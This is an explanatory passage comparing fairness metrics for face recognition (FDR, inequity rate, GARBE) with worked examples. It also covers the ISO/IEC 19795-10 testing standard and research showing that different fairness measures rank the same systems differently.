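Regulators and buyers often want one figure for how fair an algorithm is. In 2020 and 2021, two research groups proposed ways to combine the gaps in FMR and FNMR, and Howard and colleagues added a third. All three use a weight, α, between 0 and 1, with higher values giving more importance to false matches.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), from the Idiap Research Institute, uses differences:

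FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

The inequity rate (IR), from NIST, uses ratios:

IR = (highest FMR ÷ lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR ÷ lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

The Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

G = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j] ÷ (2n² × average of x)

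Here n is the number of groups and x is each group's error rate. An algorithm whose error rates are the same for every group scores 1 on the FDR, 1 on the IR and 0 on GARBE.

Suppose two groups have FMRs of 0.0001 and 0.001 and both have an FNMR of 0.01. With α at 0.5:

1. The FMRs differ by 0.0009 and the FNMRs by nothing, so the FDR is 1 − 0.5 × 0.0009, or 0.99955.
2. The ratio of the FMRs is 10 and the ratio of the FNMRs is 1. The IR is the square root of 10, or about 3.16.
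3. The Gini coefficient is 0.82 for the FMRs and 0 for the FNMRs, so GARBE is 0.41.

The FDR is nearly perfect even though impostors are accepted ten times as often in one group as in the other. False match rates are tiny in any usable system, so the differences between them are tiny too. A second algorithm with equal false match rates, but false non-match rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, can get a worse FDR even though its error rates differ far less in relative terms.

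| Measure | Fair value | Tenfold gap in FMR | FNMRs of 1.0% and 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 1 | 0.99955 | 0.99950 |
| IR | 1 | 3.16 | 1.05 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The second algorithm is slightly less fair by FDR, so a buyer using that metric to rank the two would choose the first, which has the tenfold gap.

Howard and colleagues found the same weakness in the figures they had copied from NIST. More than 95% of the algorithms had an FDR between 0.9 and 1, and nearly all the variation came from false non-matches. False matches typically contributed half of the result only when α reached 0.99. An operator who set α to 0.5 to give both errors equal importance would in effect ignore false matches.

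The IR avoids this but has no upper limit, and it fails if a group has no errors, because the formula then divides by zero. A small study divided into many groups will often have some with no errors, as the table of 50 groups shows.

GARBE can handle zeros and always lies between 0 and 1. It was also the only one of the three measures to meet all of Howard and colleagues' criteria for a good measure, though they had also written its formula. But its results can be unreliable when errors are few. If one of two groups has a single false match and the other has none, the Gini coefficient for false matches reaches its maximum of 1 because of one pair of pictures.

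The choice of groups also affects GARBE. Three equally large groups with error rates of 0.05%, 0.05% and 0.10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If a tester merges the worst group with one of the others, and the merged group's rate is the average of the two, the coefficient falls to 0.20. (Howard and colleagues illustrate the risk with an example in which the coefficient falls to zero, but they add up the errors of the merged groups without allowing for the larger number of comparisons.)

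No fairness measure is enough by itself, since an algorithm that rejects everyone treats all groups equally. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted fairness against accuracy and kept only the algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both, which left nine of 126. One of these had an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, while another was less accurate but fairer, with an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer choosing among the nine still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

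Kotwal and Marcel prefer to avoid thresholds. One of their indices compares the gap between the average mated score and the average non-mated score across groups. It uses all the comparisons instead of only the errors, which helps when data are scarce. But false matches come from the few non-mated comparisons with unusually high scores. Two groups can have the same averages and very different numbers of these high scores, and the index would not show the difference.

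### What the ISO/IEC standard requires

The first international standard for these tests, 19795-10, came out in October 2024 after more than four years of work. ISO/IEC (2024) wrote it for biometric recognition in general, so it applies to fingerprints and voices as well as faces. It requires testers to write a plan before the test, which must state:

- which groups they will compare, and how they will establish who belongs to them
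- which error rates and measures of difference they will use, and how large a gap is of interest
- how they will control for other factors
- how many people or samples they are aiming for, and what risks they accept of reporting a gap that doesn't exist or missing one that does

These rules address several of the weaknesses above. A tester who has to state the sample size and the gap they want to detect in advance will notice that six comparisons per group are too few to detect most gaps. The standard also covers failures to enrol and acquire, which the FNMR leaves out, and transaction time.

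Testers should not infer a person's group from the biometric sample. ISO/IEC gives the example of a lens that distorts the apparent shape of a face, which could change both the group assigned to the person and the match score. Group and score would then seem related even if the person's real group made no difference. For sex, the standard accepts only self-report or DNA. Many public face datasets fall short of this because annotators or software assigned the labels from the pictures.

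For comparing more than two groups, the standard offers either the Gini coefficient or the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Formulas that combine false matches and false non-matches into one number appear only in a non-binding annex. Vemury and Howard reported in 2022 that the drafters had already deprecated these formulas.

The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap may be, so a test can comply fully even if it finds a hundredfold difference. It also excludes age, gender and emotion estimation, and names disability as relevant without discussing it. Its catalogue entry shows that ISO/IEC marked it for revision in January 2025, three months after publication.

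### Measures that disagree

The standard's options can make the same result look quite different. For the two groups with FMRs of 0.0001 and 0.001, the worst rate is 10 times the best, 3.2 times the geometric mean and 1.8 times the ordinary average. NIST publishes all three ratios for each algorithm, along with a Gini coefficient and a measure of spread.

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, a study from Idiap, tested language models on faces using four measures of fairness, which ranked the models differently. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference in false match rate between ethnic groups on one benchmark, at two percentage points. But by the Gini coefficient it was less fair than Qwen2-VL-2B, with 0.092 against 0.059. Qwen2-VL-2B had an equal error rate of 34%, so it wrongly accepted about a third of strangers in every group. At strict thresholds, some groups had no false matches,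 so the ratios between groups' rates were often undefined.

Even the Gini coefficient has more than one version. Howard and colleagues correct it for a small number of groups, but the Idiap researchers left that correction out. For the two groups in the worked example, the coefficient is 0.82 with the correction and 0.41 without it.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports high disagreement between measures for two face recognition models, but the evidence is weak. The study grouped people by the first letter of their names, so it doesn't concern demographic bias. Its figures also conflict. One group has a reported accuracy of 90%, but its false positive rate of 5% and false negative rate of 3% would mean an accuracy of at least 95%. In the same table, all three measures rank the four groups in the same order, despite the reported disagreement.

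Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias. Fime sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the worked examples above support its conclusion. In October, Sanon (2026) described the research in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* as evidence that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

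Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond base metric* that researchers often overlook how they combine the results of many subgroups into one figure. The ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest will usually be larger across 50 groups than across five, partly because extreme results are more likely to occur by chance when there are more groups. An average across the 50 would hide a single group with a very high error rate.

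Linghu and colleagues write that most face verification papers still report each group's accuracy at the threshold that works best for that group, though they give no count. They note that the standard recommends using one threshold for everyone.

Accuracy would be a poor measure even at a common threshold. With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, the two groups in the worked example would have accuracies of 99.50% and 99.45%, which would almost hide the tenfold gap in false matches. Separate thresholds can shrink the apparent gap further. Linghu and colleagues say the results overstate fairness. They report them so that readers can compare their method with earlier ones, but strongly discourage others from using them.
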